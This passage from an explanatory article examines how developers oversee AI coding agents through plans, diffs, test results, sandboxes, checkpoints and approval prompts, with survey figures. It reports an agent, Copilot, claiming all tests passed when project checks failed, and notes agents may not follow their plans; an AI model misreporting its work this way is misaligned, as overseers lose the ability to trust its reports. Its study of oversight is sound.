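| Smaller tasks and diffs | Reading and testing each change | Problems in how the pieces fit together |
| Test results | Code that fails or breaks existing features | A misreading shared by the code and its tests |
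| Sandboxes | Damage outside the permitted area | Damage inside it |
| Checkpoints | Unwanted edits | Leaked data and changes to outside systems |
| Automatic screening | Dangerous commands among many harmless ones | Actions that seem authorised but weren't |

Developers seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of permission requests. Some rejections may just mean the user had a better idea. Still, a plan addresses the problem developers most often intervene to correct. If an agent's plan for `add_to_basket` is to remove the item when the quantity is zero, the developer can correct it before the agent writes the function and a matching test.

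An agent may not follow its plan, though some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work. Comparing the finished diff with the plan is safer. Smaller tasks make that comparison easier but require more hand-offs. In the survey, 55% of respondents found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. An editor could reduce repeated reading by marking what has changed since the developer's last review.

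Test results are most useful when they come from a source other than the agent. In one pull request that Cynthia and colleagues describe, Copilot reported that all tests were passing, but the project's automated checks failed again. The developer eventually merged the change with two checks still failing. If the tool showed the actual results beside the diff, developers could easily dismiss such a claim.

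Developers can safely approve fewer individual actions when an agent runs in a sandbox. Of the respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 82% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. But Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and that network access weakens the isolation.

Rules written in advance don't necessarily work better than approval prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer excessive actions than either approving each action or having a model review the actions. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which prompted them for a decision, and they then approved most of the excessive actions.

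Checkpoints help with mistakes nobody caught in time, provided the action is reversible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents of many kinds, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Even so, if the same rate applied to coding sessions with four messages and ten actions after each, about one irreversible action would occur every three sessions. Approval prompts would be far less tiring if they appeared only for irreversible actions.

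Such prompts would also need to show what the action will do. Most current prompts show the command on a single line. For `python3 setup.py`, a more useful prompt would list the files the script will change and the services it will contact, perhaps after a trial run in a sandbox. Wu and colleagues recommend previews of this kind, but leave future experiments to test whether they improve developers' decisions or only increase their confidence.
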